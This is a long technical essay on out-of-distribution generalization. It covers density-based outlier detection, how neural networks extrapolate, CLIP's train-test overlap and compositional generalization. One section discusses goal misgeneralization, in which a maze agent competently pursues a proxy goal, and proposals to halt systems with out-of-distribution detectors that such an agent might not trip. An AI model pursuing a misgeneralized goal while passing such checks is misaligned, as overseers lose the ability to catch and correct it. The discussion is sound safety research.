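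If the support includes only strings that occur in the training text, nearly every possible string is outside it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them. Depending on the definition, then, the support includes either every string or almost no new ones.

Low probability does not pick out strange text. If a model needs two bits per token to encode ordinary prose, a 1,000-token page has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Ten random tokens, at around 16 bits each, have a far higher probability of about 2⁻¹⁶⁰. Perplexity removes this effect of length by averaging over tokens. But perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the text, so it is circular to define out-of-distribution text by high perplexity and then explain the model's poor predictions by saying the text is out-of-distribution.

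Le Lan and Dinh note that probabilities over discrete inputs also depend on arbitrary choices about which inputs count as the same, including how the text is divided into tokens and even what language it is in. Such choices seem to me unavoidable for text, where the useful statements are about how often kinds of text, such as requests for medical advice, appear in training and in use.

### Density depends on the coordinates

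Photographs and other continuous data bring a further complication, because a density is probability per unit of volume and so depends on how we choose to measure the data. Suppose a machine cuts squares of card whose side lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. Measured by side, every square has the same density, 1. Measured by area, the density is 1/(2√a), which is 5 for a square with a 10-centimetre side and about 0.56 for one with a 90-centimetre side. The smaller square now looks nine times as typical as the larger one, though the machine and the squares are the same.

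In general, when an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by the factor by which f stretches volume there. The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together, but the probability of any set of points does not change.

Le Lan and Dinh use this rule to show that a density value by itself reveals little about whether a point is an outlier. If a density is positive everywhere on a convex set, one standard transformation turns it into a uniform distribution on a cube, where every point has density 1. Stretching and squeezing a single coordinate can also give each point almost any density, and can even reverse the original ranking. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A normal distribution, for example,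 stays the same, but an outlier now sits where a regular point used to be. Even a perfect density model and a standard, well-understood distribution are therefore not enough to determine which points are outliers.

They also constructed an example that needs no contrived transformation. It is a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with a few scattered white ones that any viewer would pick out. About one pixel in 1,001 is white. (The paper prints one in 1,001³, but the densities it states are equal only with 1,001.) The black pixels are spread over a colour volume a thousand times larger than that of the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. One pixel in 10,000 is dark grey, slightly lighter than the black ones, and these pixels have a tenth of that density. A detector based on density therefore flags the dark grey pixels, which are almost invisible, and passes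 the white ones.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density can mislead even when nobody scrambles the coordinates on purpose, because natural coordinates such as pixel values already result from camera sensors, image processing and resizing that nobody chose with outliers in mind. That seems right, but their theorems show only that density can mislead in some coordinates, not how badly it misleads in the ones people use.

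The density ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates divides the densities of P and Q by the same stretching factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the bound on deployment loss also holds in any coordinates. However, to use the ratio we must know something about Q.

### House numbers more likely than horses

Le Lan and Dinh were responding to an experimental failure. A 1990s proposal was to train a second model to estimate the density of the training inputs, and to make no prediction for any input whose density was too low. By 2018, several kinds of generative model (models that learn to produce new examples like their training data) could compute or approximate such densities for images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested them in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018).

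"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports that Glow, a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, gave higher likelihood to photographed house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to new CIFAR-10 images. Likelihood is measured in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that difference makes the model's probability density for a house number typically about 2³³⁰⁰ times its density for a new CIFAR-10 image. Glow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits higher likelihood than new pictures of clothing (1.833 bits against 2.958).

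Two other types of model showed the same pattern, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers doesn't assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as arising particularly when the new data are "simpler" than the training set.

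Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by variance. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers in SVHN vary less around them in all three colour channels (about 50, 53 and 54, against 62, 59 and 68 for CIFAR-10). If the model's likelihood peaks near the average and falls off in every direction, images that vary less are closer to the peak. They say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Their derivation is approximate and covers only a restricted version of Glow, but fading images towards grey, which reduces their variance, did raise their likelihood, as the explanation predicts.

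A point can have high density even if the region around it has almost no probability. A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away. A sample near the centre would be extraordinarily unlikely, even though the density there is higher than at any sample we will ever draw. Similarly, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 can give images of house numbers a very high density without ever generating one.

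The follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), therefore replaced the requirement of high density with a test of whether the likelihood of new inputs is close to the likelihoods the model usually gives its training data. The test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases from 2018.

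But whether a point counts as typical also depends on how typicality is measured. Li and colleagues return to the point at the centre of a high-dimensional bell curve. It is highly atypical by its distance from the centre, which is zero, but ordinary by the average of its coordinates, which is near zero for nearly every sample too. If the data are re-expressed in coordinates that make their distribution uniform, as in Le Lan and Dinh's construction, every point passes the typicality test.

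### Detection in 2025

Most detectors in use rely on a classifier trained on the familiar classes, not on an estimate of density. They measure the classifier's confidence, or how far an input's learned features lie from those of the training data. Li and colleagues argue that this is a mistake in principle, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

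The problem persists in large models. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers for ImageNet's thousand classes on three collections of unfamiliar images. They set the confidence threshold so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet images passed, and on average 66.5% of the unfamiliar images passed too. Even with the largest model, a vision transformer that had learned its features from internet-scale data, between 45% and 56% passed. Classifiers also give low confidence to some images from the training distribution, such as those that contain several objects and so have more than one reasonable label.

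For text, Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar material. At the same threshold, 95% or more of sentence pairs drawn from image captions were classified as familiar. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, they report between 83% and 88% in their table but over 92% in their text.

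Better measures of uncertainty don't fix this. One approach is to train several models, or one model with a range of plausible parameters, and flag inputs on which the predictions disagree. But with enough familiar training data, the range of plausible parameters shrinks to almost nothing, and so does the disagreement, even on unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

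Generative models did no better in their tests. Li and colleagues fitted a bell curve to a classifier's features for each ImageNet class, then deliberately made the fit worse. Detection of unfamiliar images improved as the fit to the familiar data worsened. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet was very poor at detecting pictures of textures as unfamiliar, and could often reconstruct noisy versions of them accurately without having trained on them.

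Järve and colleagues defend using low density to detect unfamiliar inputs when those inputs are spread uniformly over the space. P_O(x) is then constant, so the ratio P_O(x)/P_I(x) depends only on P_I(x), and flagging low density is the best possible test. They suspect that pixels are the wrong space for this test and that a network's features suit it better. They conjecture that some change of coordinates always makes the unfamiliar inputs uniform. Le Lan and Dinh's cube construction does this for a wide class of distributions, but it requires already knowing the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs.

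To test the idea, they trained a diffusion model, which learns a distribution by learning to remove noise, on the features of a ResNet-18 classifier for each of three image collections. They compared the diffusion model's density estimates with six leading detectors that used the same classifiers. The table gives AUROC in percent for unfamiliar images that resemble the training collection ("near") and for ones that differ more ("far"). The column for a single bell curve gives the results of a much cruder density estimate on the same features.

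| Training collection | Unfamiliar images | Diffusion model's density | Single bell curve's density | Best of the six other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 87.3 | 69.2 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 91.7 | 75.4 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 76.2 | 70.5 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.4 | 67.2 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 52.2 | 70.9 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 63.8 | 77.2 | 93.9 |

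On the two CIFAR collections, density measured in features scores within a few points of the best methods, without the reversal that Nalisnick and colleagues found in pixels. On ImageNet-200, it is close to guessing for near images, and the crude bell curve does better. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned for ImageNet-200, which is plausible, but their summary that density gives "mostly comparable results" to the leading detectors is accurate only for the CIFAR collections.

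Their finding that better density models usually detect unfamiliar inputs better appears to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that worse models did better. Both results are consistent with the theory. How well low density signals an unfamiliar input depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, and a model can describe the familiar data better without getting better at ranking familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

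Li and colleagues found that some classifiers were much better at detecting one of the unfamiliar collections, with hardly any change in ordinary accuracy. Those classifiers had been pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which was also the source of the images in that collection. The images were therefore new only relative to the last stage of training.

Training a network to detect out-of-distribution inputs can also make it less accurate on shifted ones. Outlier exposure, a popular method, trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of sample outliers. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection of new classes mostly improved, but accuracy on noisy or restyled images of the old classes fell by more than 10%. Similarly, typed digits have nearly zero probability under the training distribution of a network that learned from handwritten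 ones. If the network reads them correctly, flagging them has no benefit, and training it to give low-confidence predictions on them makes it worse at reading digits.

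## How networks behave far from their training data

A network trained on handwritten digits may read typed ones correctly because its later layers receive only the features that earlier layers compute, and a typed 7's features may be close to those of thousands of handwritten 7s. An input's distance from the training data therefore depends on the network as well as the input.

### Distance inside the network

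A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant (a bias) to each resulting number, and applies a simple nonlinear function. If two inputs differ by δ, they differ by Wδ after the multiplication. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and W multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0.01. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 100) start 100 apart and end 1 apart, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) start 1 apart and end 3 apart, so the two inputs that started farther apart end up closer together than the other two.

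Training sets a network's weights, so it also determines which differences between inputs affect the network's features. Moving an animal three pixels to the left changes a large share of the pixel values in a photograph, but a network that sorts animals by species does better if its features hardly change. In text, "My laptop won't start" and "The computer is dead" share no words, while "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have exactly the same ones. A network that answers questions well has to represent the first two sentences similarly and the other two differently.

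An adversarial image has been altered so slightly that a viewer hardly notices, yet the classifier's answer changes. Yousefzadeh reports that such images lie recognizably close to the boundaries between classes in the 64-dimensional feature space of a ResNet. Closeness to a boundary in pixel space does not help detect them.

Inputs with similar features are alike in the ways the network learned to respond to during training, which may not be the ways that matter to its users. This is why the classifier of cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks.

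### Chollet's learned surface

François Chollet argues that deep networks generalize mainly because new inputs lie near training examples on a learned surface. In the AI Podcast's interview *François Chollet*, he describes the networks as very large models that map one space to another continuously. Because the map is continuous, an input close enough to a training example gets an output close to that example's, and the network can interpolate between examples. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in February 2024, Chollet applies this to language models. He says they work "via memorization and interpolation", which is very useful for known tasks that match the training data but fails when a system must adapt to novelty. *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, a forum post, quotes a similar passage in which he makes an exception for models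 that run inside a search loop.

Balestriero and colleagues tried to answer views of this kind by showing that nearly all test images fall outside the convex hull of the training data in ResNet-18's features too. But Chollet uses "interpolation" to mean movement along a curved surface, which can pass outside the hull, so the result doesn't refute his view.

This defense of the view is a little too easy, because a surface with enough bends can pass through any set of correct answers, so we could call every success "interpolation" after the fact. Requiring continuity doesn't rule out much either, since Yousefzadeh's polynomials are continuous and still diverge outside the range where they agree. To test the view, we have to measure how close an input is to the training data without looking at whether the network got it right, and then check whether accuracy falls with distance. Bonnasse-Gahot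 found such a relation, and the most thorough attempt at this kind of test concerns a model called CLIP.

### Did CLIP already have the test images?

OpenAI's CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. It can classify images by matching them to descriptions, with no further training. Classifiers trained on ImageNet photos do badly on drawings of the same objects, while CLIP does well. Many researchers took this as evidence that CLIP generalizes out of distribution, but another possible explanation is that its training data included similar drawings.

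Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used a CLIP model to turn each image into a vector, or list of numbers. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. About 3.1% of the drawings in a test set called ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in the training data, a public web collection called LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. Accuracy rose with similarity: CLIP classified about 35% of the drawings correctly when their closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when there was a duplicate.

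This correlation fits Chollet's view, but it could also arise because unusual drawings are harder to recognize. So they retrained CLIP on altered data. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every image in the web collection that was more similar to the drawing than that ImageNet image. Afterwards the web data was no closer to the test drawings than ImageNet was. They did the same for ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and then for six test sets at once. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent.

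| Training data | Images deleted | New ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 million images | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without images too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without images too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without images too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

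The deletions lowered CLIP's accuracy on the drawings by about five points, to 44.8%. The trend among ImageNet-trained models predicts roughly 14% for a model with the same accuracy on photographs (68.3%). So similarity to the closest training image explains only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

However, deleting drawings of dogs that resemble a test drawing of a dog leaves drawings of cats and teapots in the data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed a whole style. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At the classifiers' strictest setting, at least 7.9% of the web collection were renditions, against 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. After the earlier deletions, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million,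 were still renditions.

CLIP did markedly worse on renditions when trained on 57 million natural images alone. The paper's abstract concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is a stronger claim than the paper makes elsewhere, where it attributes "a significant portion" of the performance to renditions in the training data and reports some generalization from one style to the other.

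Drawings as a style were out-of-distribution, in the probability sense, for the ImageNet models but not for CLIP. The earlier result still holds in a narrower form, since CLIP could classify a drawing well without any very similar drawing in its training data, as long as it had trained on other drawings.

### Straight lines outside the training range

Closeness to training examples does little to predict how a network behaves on inputs far from all of them. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies this behavior in plain feedforward networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The paper defines extrapolation as predicting outside the support of the training distribution, not outside the convex hull of the sample.

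Suppose an input t·v moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v as t increases. A ReLU unit in the first layer computes max(0, t(w·v) + b), where w is its list of weights and b its bias. Because t(w·v) + b is a straight line in t, it changes sign at most once, and after that the unit is either off or exactly linear. Past the last unit's switching point, a two-layer network's output is therefore also a straight line in t. Deeper ReLU networks also have finitely many switching points along any ray, so their output eventually becomes a straight line too.

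This argument shows only that the network eventually becomes linear. Xu and colleagues prove that for two-layer networks the slope along each ray approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps. Ordinary networks seem to become linear even sooner. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, the researchers sampled 5,000 directions and fitted a straight line to the predictions from the edge of the training range to about ten times that range. Over 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect line.

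Suppose a network has learned x² from examples between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so if the network keeps that slope beyond the edge, it follows the line 2x − 1. It then predicts 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. A real network's final slope will differ somewhat from 2, but no straight line can stay close to the curve for long. Xu and colleagues found large errors of this kind for quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

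The same networks can predict correctly at any distance if the target is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. Errors outside the training range were much larger when the training data had one coordinate fixed at 0.1 or some coordinates always positive. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

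A network's behaviour far from its training data also depends partly on its architecture. For example, a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points, can be trained to find the length of the shortest path through a road map. The standard method repeatedly updates each point's distance from the start by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the road from that neighbour, then taking the smallest result. If the architecture takes the minimum, the learned part only has to add two numbers, which is a linear operation. Networks built this way predicted path lengths well on larger maps than those in training. If the architecture takes a sum instead, the learned part must imitate a minimum, which it can do within the training range but not far beyond it.

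### Drift to the best constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks usually become less confident as inputs become stranger, and that their predictions drift towards the same answer whatever the input. Linear growth seems to imply overconfidence instead. A classifier's odds between two classes are e raised to the difference in their scores, so if that difference grows by 2 with each unit of distance, the odds become about 22,000 times higher after five more units.

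That answer is close to what the paper calls the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input. This solution depends on the labels and the loss function.

| What the network learns to output | Loss function | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each class | Cross-entropy | The frequency of each class in training |
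| A number | Squared error | The average label |
| A number and its uncertainty | Gaussian likelihood | The average label, with the full spread of the labels as the uncertainty |

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on shifted versions such as sketches, blurred faces and skin photographs from other countries. They measured the shift by training a second model to distinguish shifted inputs from training inputs and recording its average confidence, which is 0.5 if the two look alike and 1 if the model can always distinguish them. The larger the shift, the closer the predictions came to the best constant answer. This held for all three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and a small transformer.

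The networks that also predicted their own uncertainty gave larger uncertainties as the shift grew. Outputs that merely shrink towards zero would not produce this, although they could explain the drift in classifiers, where they spread probability evenly over the classes.

The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model is probably less confident about those anyway.

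Kang and colleagues argue that after training, each layer's weight matrix responds strongly to the few input directions that training examples occupy and weakly to the rest. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so multiplying them by the matrix gives smaller values. Later layers shrink them further, until the output comes almost entirely from the biases, which are the same for every input. They measured this shrinkage in networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also replaced the features at a late layer with zeros and found that the biases alone gave nearly the best constant answer.

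Their theorems cover simplified ReLU networks, where training favours weight matrices that respond to little more than one direction. In this setting, the final bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias matches the best constant answer only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

The conflict with Xu and colleagues mostly disappears once we distinguish inputs that are far from the training data because they are large from inputs that are far because they point in an unfamiliar direction. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases exactly doubles its output, so the response gets stronger as an input grows in a familiar direction. The response is weaker when an input stays the same size but points in an unfamiliar direction. Most of the shifts that Kang and colleagues studied are of this kind,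 since pixel values have a fixed maximum and photographs can't be scaled up very far.

There are exceptions. Adversarial versions of handwritten digits produced larger features than ordinary digits did, and predictions farther from the constant answer. Kang and colleagues found another exception in a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. When they blurred the faces, the predicted ages drifted to the constant as expected, but when they scattered random bright and dark pixels over the faces, the predicted ages rose away from it. They suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

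### When the default is cautious

Whether the best constant answer is a safe one depends on the training objective. Kang and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 task with a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. They trained one network to predict the reward of each option. Guessing a class without using the image is right one time in ten and earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain. This network abstained more often as the test images shifted further from the training data. An ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on images like those in training but much lower rewards on the shifted ones. It never abstained, because "abstain" was not among its training labels.

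*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that language models answer unfamiliar questions by defaulting to the responses that fine-tuning taught them for such questions. The experiments used a multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and a trivia set (TriviaQA) and varied only how fine-tuning treated the unfamiliar examples. The model's default answers changed accordingly. If fine-tuning supplies the correct letter for exam questions that the model can't answer, the model learns to guess each letter as often as it was correct. If the label were "I don't know", the model would learn to say that in the same way.

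### Losing the skill or keeping it

A mouse whose features had faded in this way would respond to every maze alike. Suppose it had learned by copying an expert in mazes with the cheese at the top left, so that most of the expert's moves were up or left. Its best constant answer would be a mixture of up and left, and it would drift roughly towards the usual corner until a wall stopped it. An observer might take this for pursuit of the corner, but the mouse could no longer find its way, which makes it a capability failure in the terms of Shah and colleagues. (Kang and colleagues leave tasks with many steps to future work, so this is a guess about such a mouse.)

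Goal misgeneralization requires features that still work outside the training distribution. The mouse that runs skilfully to an empty corner still has features that represent walls, openings and its own position, and they guide it as well as they did in training. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws a hopeful conclusion from a related point in a passage that opens the forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*. He argues that a harmful failure needs intelligent behaviour, and that gradient descent makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part is active in training. A harmful failure must therefore use parts of the model that were already active in training. From this, the thread's opening post conjectures that a system too far out of distribution to be aligned won't act intelligently either.

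The replies accept much of the premise but reject the conjecture. One agrees that the same machinery is at work in both settings, but denies that it must aim at the same goal. Another argues that a model relies on many abstractions, some of which hold farther from the training data than others, and that those behind its alignment may fail before those behind its abilities. For example, when the cheese is moved, "the cheese is in the corner" stops being true, while "walls block the way" remains true.

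The conjecture seems most plausible for inputs that are unfamiliar in every respect. If a maze differs so much from the training mazes that the features fade, the mouse loses its skill along with its goal. If the maze differs in no way that matters, the proxy goal and the intended one lead to the same moves. A network is most likely to pursue the wrong goal competently when an input is novel in some respects and recognizable in others. If the suspicion about wrinkles is right, the age estimator shows how this can happen in a single feature. It had never been given speckled faces, but its response to rough texture still worked, and it gave a definite wrong answer instead of a vague one.

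This limits what a detector of unfamiliar inputs can do about goals. A commenter in the same thread proposes shutting a system down whenever its input leaves the training distribution. An autoencoder would compress each input, and the system would stop if too much of the input was left unexplained. In his example, a factory robot opens an emergency exit while retrieving a dropped part, the autoencoder fails to compress the daylight outside, and the robot halts. A reply gives a different example, in which someone installs a new machine with its own AI on the factory floor. The robot has never worked alongside another AI, but the machine may look enough like other machinery to compress well, or it may compress to the wrong description.

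The first commenter then suggests having the system predict what it will sense next and stopping it when prediction errors accumulate. That would catch a robot that misunderstands its surroundings. But a mouse on its way to the empty corner could predict every wall and turn correctly, so the check would find no error unless the mouse also predicted whether it would find cheese.

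## When familiar parts determine the answer for a new combination

An input that is partly new and partly familiar is often a new combination of familiar parts. For example, a mouse that has found cheese at the bottom right only in small mazes might face a large maze with the cheese there. How the parts combine determines whether a learner's knowledge of them is enough to fix the right answer for the new combination or leaves every answer possible.

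### Situations as lists of factors

We can describe a situation as a list of factors z = (z₁, …, z_k), where each factor is a property that varies independently, such as an object's shape, colour or size. With k factors of n values each, there are nᵏ combinations. The model trains on some of these and is tested on others. In an example from *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a picture of a small blue cube tests a new combination if the training distribution gives "small, cube, blue" zero probability.

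Each part of a new combination must be familiar from training. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, require each factor, taken alone, to have the same support in training as at test time, so the blue cube would be a different problem if training had no blue objects. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, call any input outside the training support "out-of-support", and more specifically "out-of-combination" if each of its parts is familiar. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, also require a given combination to look the same at test time as in training, so that only the frequencies of combinations change.

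These definitions describe the inputs. Whether a learner can work out the right answers also depends on f(z), the function that gives them.

### Filling in a table from five cells

Suppose a café sells three kinds of drink in three sizes, and each price is the sum of one amount for the size and another for the kind. A customer has seen the price of tea in every size and the price of every drink in small, which is five of the nine prices.

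| | Tea | Coffee | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 (seen) | 3 (seen) | 4 (seen) |
| Medium | 3 (seen) | 4 | 5 |
| Large | 5 (seen) | 6 | 7 |

A large tea costs 3 more than a small one. The charge for size doesn't depend on the drink, so a large chocolate also costs 3 more than a small one, for a total of 7. In general, if i is the row and j the column, f(i, j) = f(i, 1) + f(1, j) − f(1, 1). The customer can fill in the table without knowing how each price divides into a charge for size and a charge for the drink. The prices don't determine that split, because raising every size charge by 1 and lowering every drink charge by 1 leaves every price the same.

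Whether the customer can work out an unseen price depends on which cells they have seen. Suppose they have seen only the small tea, the medium coffee and the large chocolate. These cover every size and every drink, but they don't determine the price of a medium tea, because raising the charge for medium by 1 and lowering the charge for coffee by 1 would make the medium tea cost 1 more without changing the three seen prices. If the customer also sees the medium tea and the large coffee, the seen cells form a connected staircase, and the price of a small chocolate must be 2 − 3 + 4 − 6 + 7 = 4. Under the additive rule, the seen cells determine an unseen one exactly when a chain of seen cells, each sharing a row or column with the one before, connects its row to its column.

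The fraction of combinations needed as examples shrinks quickly as factors are added. For k factors with n values each, one baseline combination and every combination that differs from it in a single factor make 1 + k(n − 1) examples. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give this number as enough to cover the whole grid. With six factors of ten values, 55 examples cover a million combinations. The answer for any combination is the baseline's answer plus the change that each factor makes. An additive function on this grid has 55 independent quantities, the baseline answer and nine differences for each factor, so 54 examples would not be enough.

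Random examples are only slightly less efficient. Mahajan and colleagues prove that 2c(kn + n log n) randomly drawn combinations are enough with probability above 1 − 1/c, if n is large enough. For six factors (k = 6) with ten values each (n = 10) and a 90% chance of success (c = 10), that is about 1,660 examples, under 0.2% of the grid.

### When the factors interact

Now suppose the café may also set a surcharge or discount for particular pairs, such as large chocolate. The price becomes f(i, j) = aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ can be any number. The four unseen prices can then take any values without conflicting with the five seen ones. Neither rechecking the five seen prices nor using a better learning algorithm would determine the other four.

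The five seen prices don't determine which rule the café uses. They fit both the additive rule and a rule that multiplies each drink's price by a factor for its size, so that a large costs 2.5 times as much as a small.

| Unseen drink | Charges add | Charges multiply | Any pair may have a surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium coffee | 4 | 4.50 | any price |
| Medium chocolate | 5 | 6 | any price |
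| Large coffee | 6 | 7.50 | any price |
| Large chocolate | 7 | 10 | any price |

A learner that is unsure which rule holds can assume a looser one, but then it needs to see more cells. The additive and multiplicative rules are both special cases of a sum of two products, uᵢvⱼ + sᵢtⱼ. A customer who assumes only this must see at least eight of the nine cells. If the eight are the additive prices, the ninth must be 7. If they are the multiplicative prices, the medium row is 1.5 times the small row and adds no information, so the ninth can still be anything. Filling in such a table is called matrix completion, and *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) connects it to new combinations of factors.

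Some rules fall between the additive rule and arbitrary surcharges because only a few factors interact at a time. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) characterizes functions whose interactions stay below a fixed order. If there are six factors with ten values each and at most k of them interact, we can find the number of examples needed by counting a baseline and every combination that differs from it in at most k factors.

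| Most factors that interact at once | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (purely additive) | 55 |
| 2 | 1,270 |
| 3 | 15,850 |
| 4 | 114,265 |
| 5 | 468,559 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 |

A learner's ability to handle a new combination depends on whether it has seen the interacting parts together. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives the example of a peacock eating rice, which a learner can handle if it has learned what eating rice involves from another case, such as a chicken eating rice. In the paper's theorem, a learner can handle a new combination if, for every step of the process that generates the data, the inputs to that step have occurred together in some training example. Processes with fewer interactions have fewer inputs per step, so more new combinations meet this condition.

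### Outside the hull, with zero probability, and still determined

The café also shows that different notions of novelty can give different answers. To compare drinks geometrically, we can give each one a one-hot code, with an entry for each size and each type of drink that is 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. A large chocolate is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Every unseen combination lies outside the convex hull of the training codes, just as a new maze of zeros and ones does.

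If we allow negative weights, however, the code for a large chocolate equals the code for a large tea, plus a small chocolate, minus a small tea. These are the same weights that gave its price. Mahajan and colleagues call the combinations we can reach this way the "discrete affine hull" of the training combinations. They prove that, under an additive rule, a learner can work out the answers for exactly these combinations. Barbiero and colleagues' membership test, as printed, allows negative weights, so it is the right test here.

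| Test case | Inside the convex hull? | Training probability | Do the five seen prices fix the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chocolate, charges add | No | 0 | Yes |
| Large chocolate, any pair may have a surcharge | No | 0 | No |
| Extra-large tea, charges add | No | 0 | No |

The distance to the closest training code is also √2 in all three cases. Hull membership, probability and distance depend only on the inputs, while the last column also depends on the rule that connects inputs to answers. The density ratio is infinite in every row, so the bound on deployment loss based on training loss gives no guarantee in any of them. That bound allows for every possible pattern of failure, but a learner that uses the fact that the charges add can rule out most of those patterns, and it prices the large chocolate correctly.

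### Theorems about images and other rich outputs

Researchers have extended this reasoning from prices to images. Wiedemer and colleagues describe a picture of two sprites (small coloured shapes) as f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)). The component functions φ₁ and φ₂ each draw one sprite from its position, shape, size and colour, and the composition function C lays one drawing over the other. Their theorem concerns a model with the same C and the same split into components. If this model matches f perfectly on the training distribution, it also matches f on the test distribution, provided that:

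- C and the component functions are smooth: all are differentiable, and C can't change arbitrarily fast.
- Every value of each component that occurs in the test also occurs in training.
- The factors vary over a region with some thickness, and for each value of a component, the training examples that share it reveal, between them, how every part of the component affects the output.
- At one training point, the learned component functions already agree with the true ones.

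The proof keeps one sprite fixed and tracks how the picture changes as the other changes. This shows how the changing sprite's component function changes, and adding up those changes from the known starting point rebuilds the function. The condition on shared values is there because one sprite can hide the other. Training must show every pixel of the sprite behind at least once, which can't happen if the two are always in nearly the same place.

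The theorem makes two strong assumptions, that the model receives the true factors of every training picture and that it knows C. Wiedemer and colleagues consider the second assumption roughly true of objects in scenes and instruments in music, but not of language.

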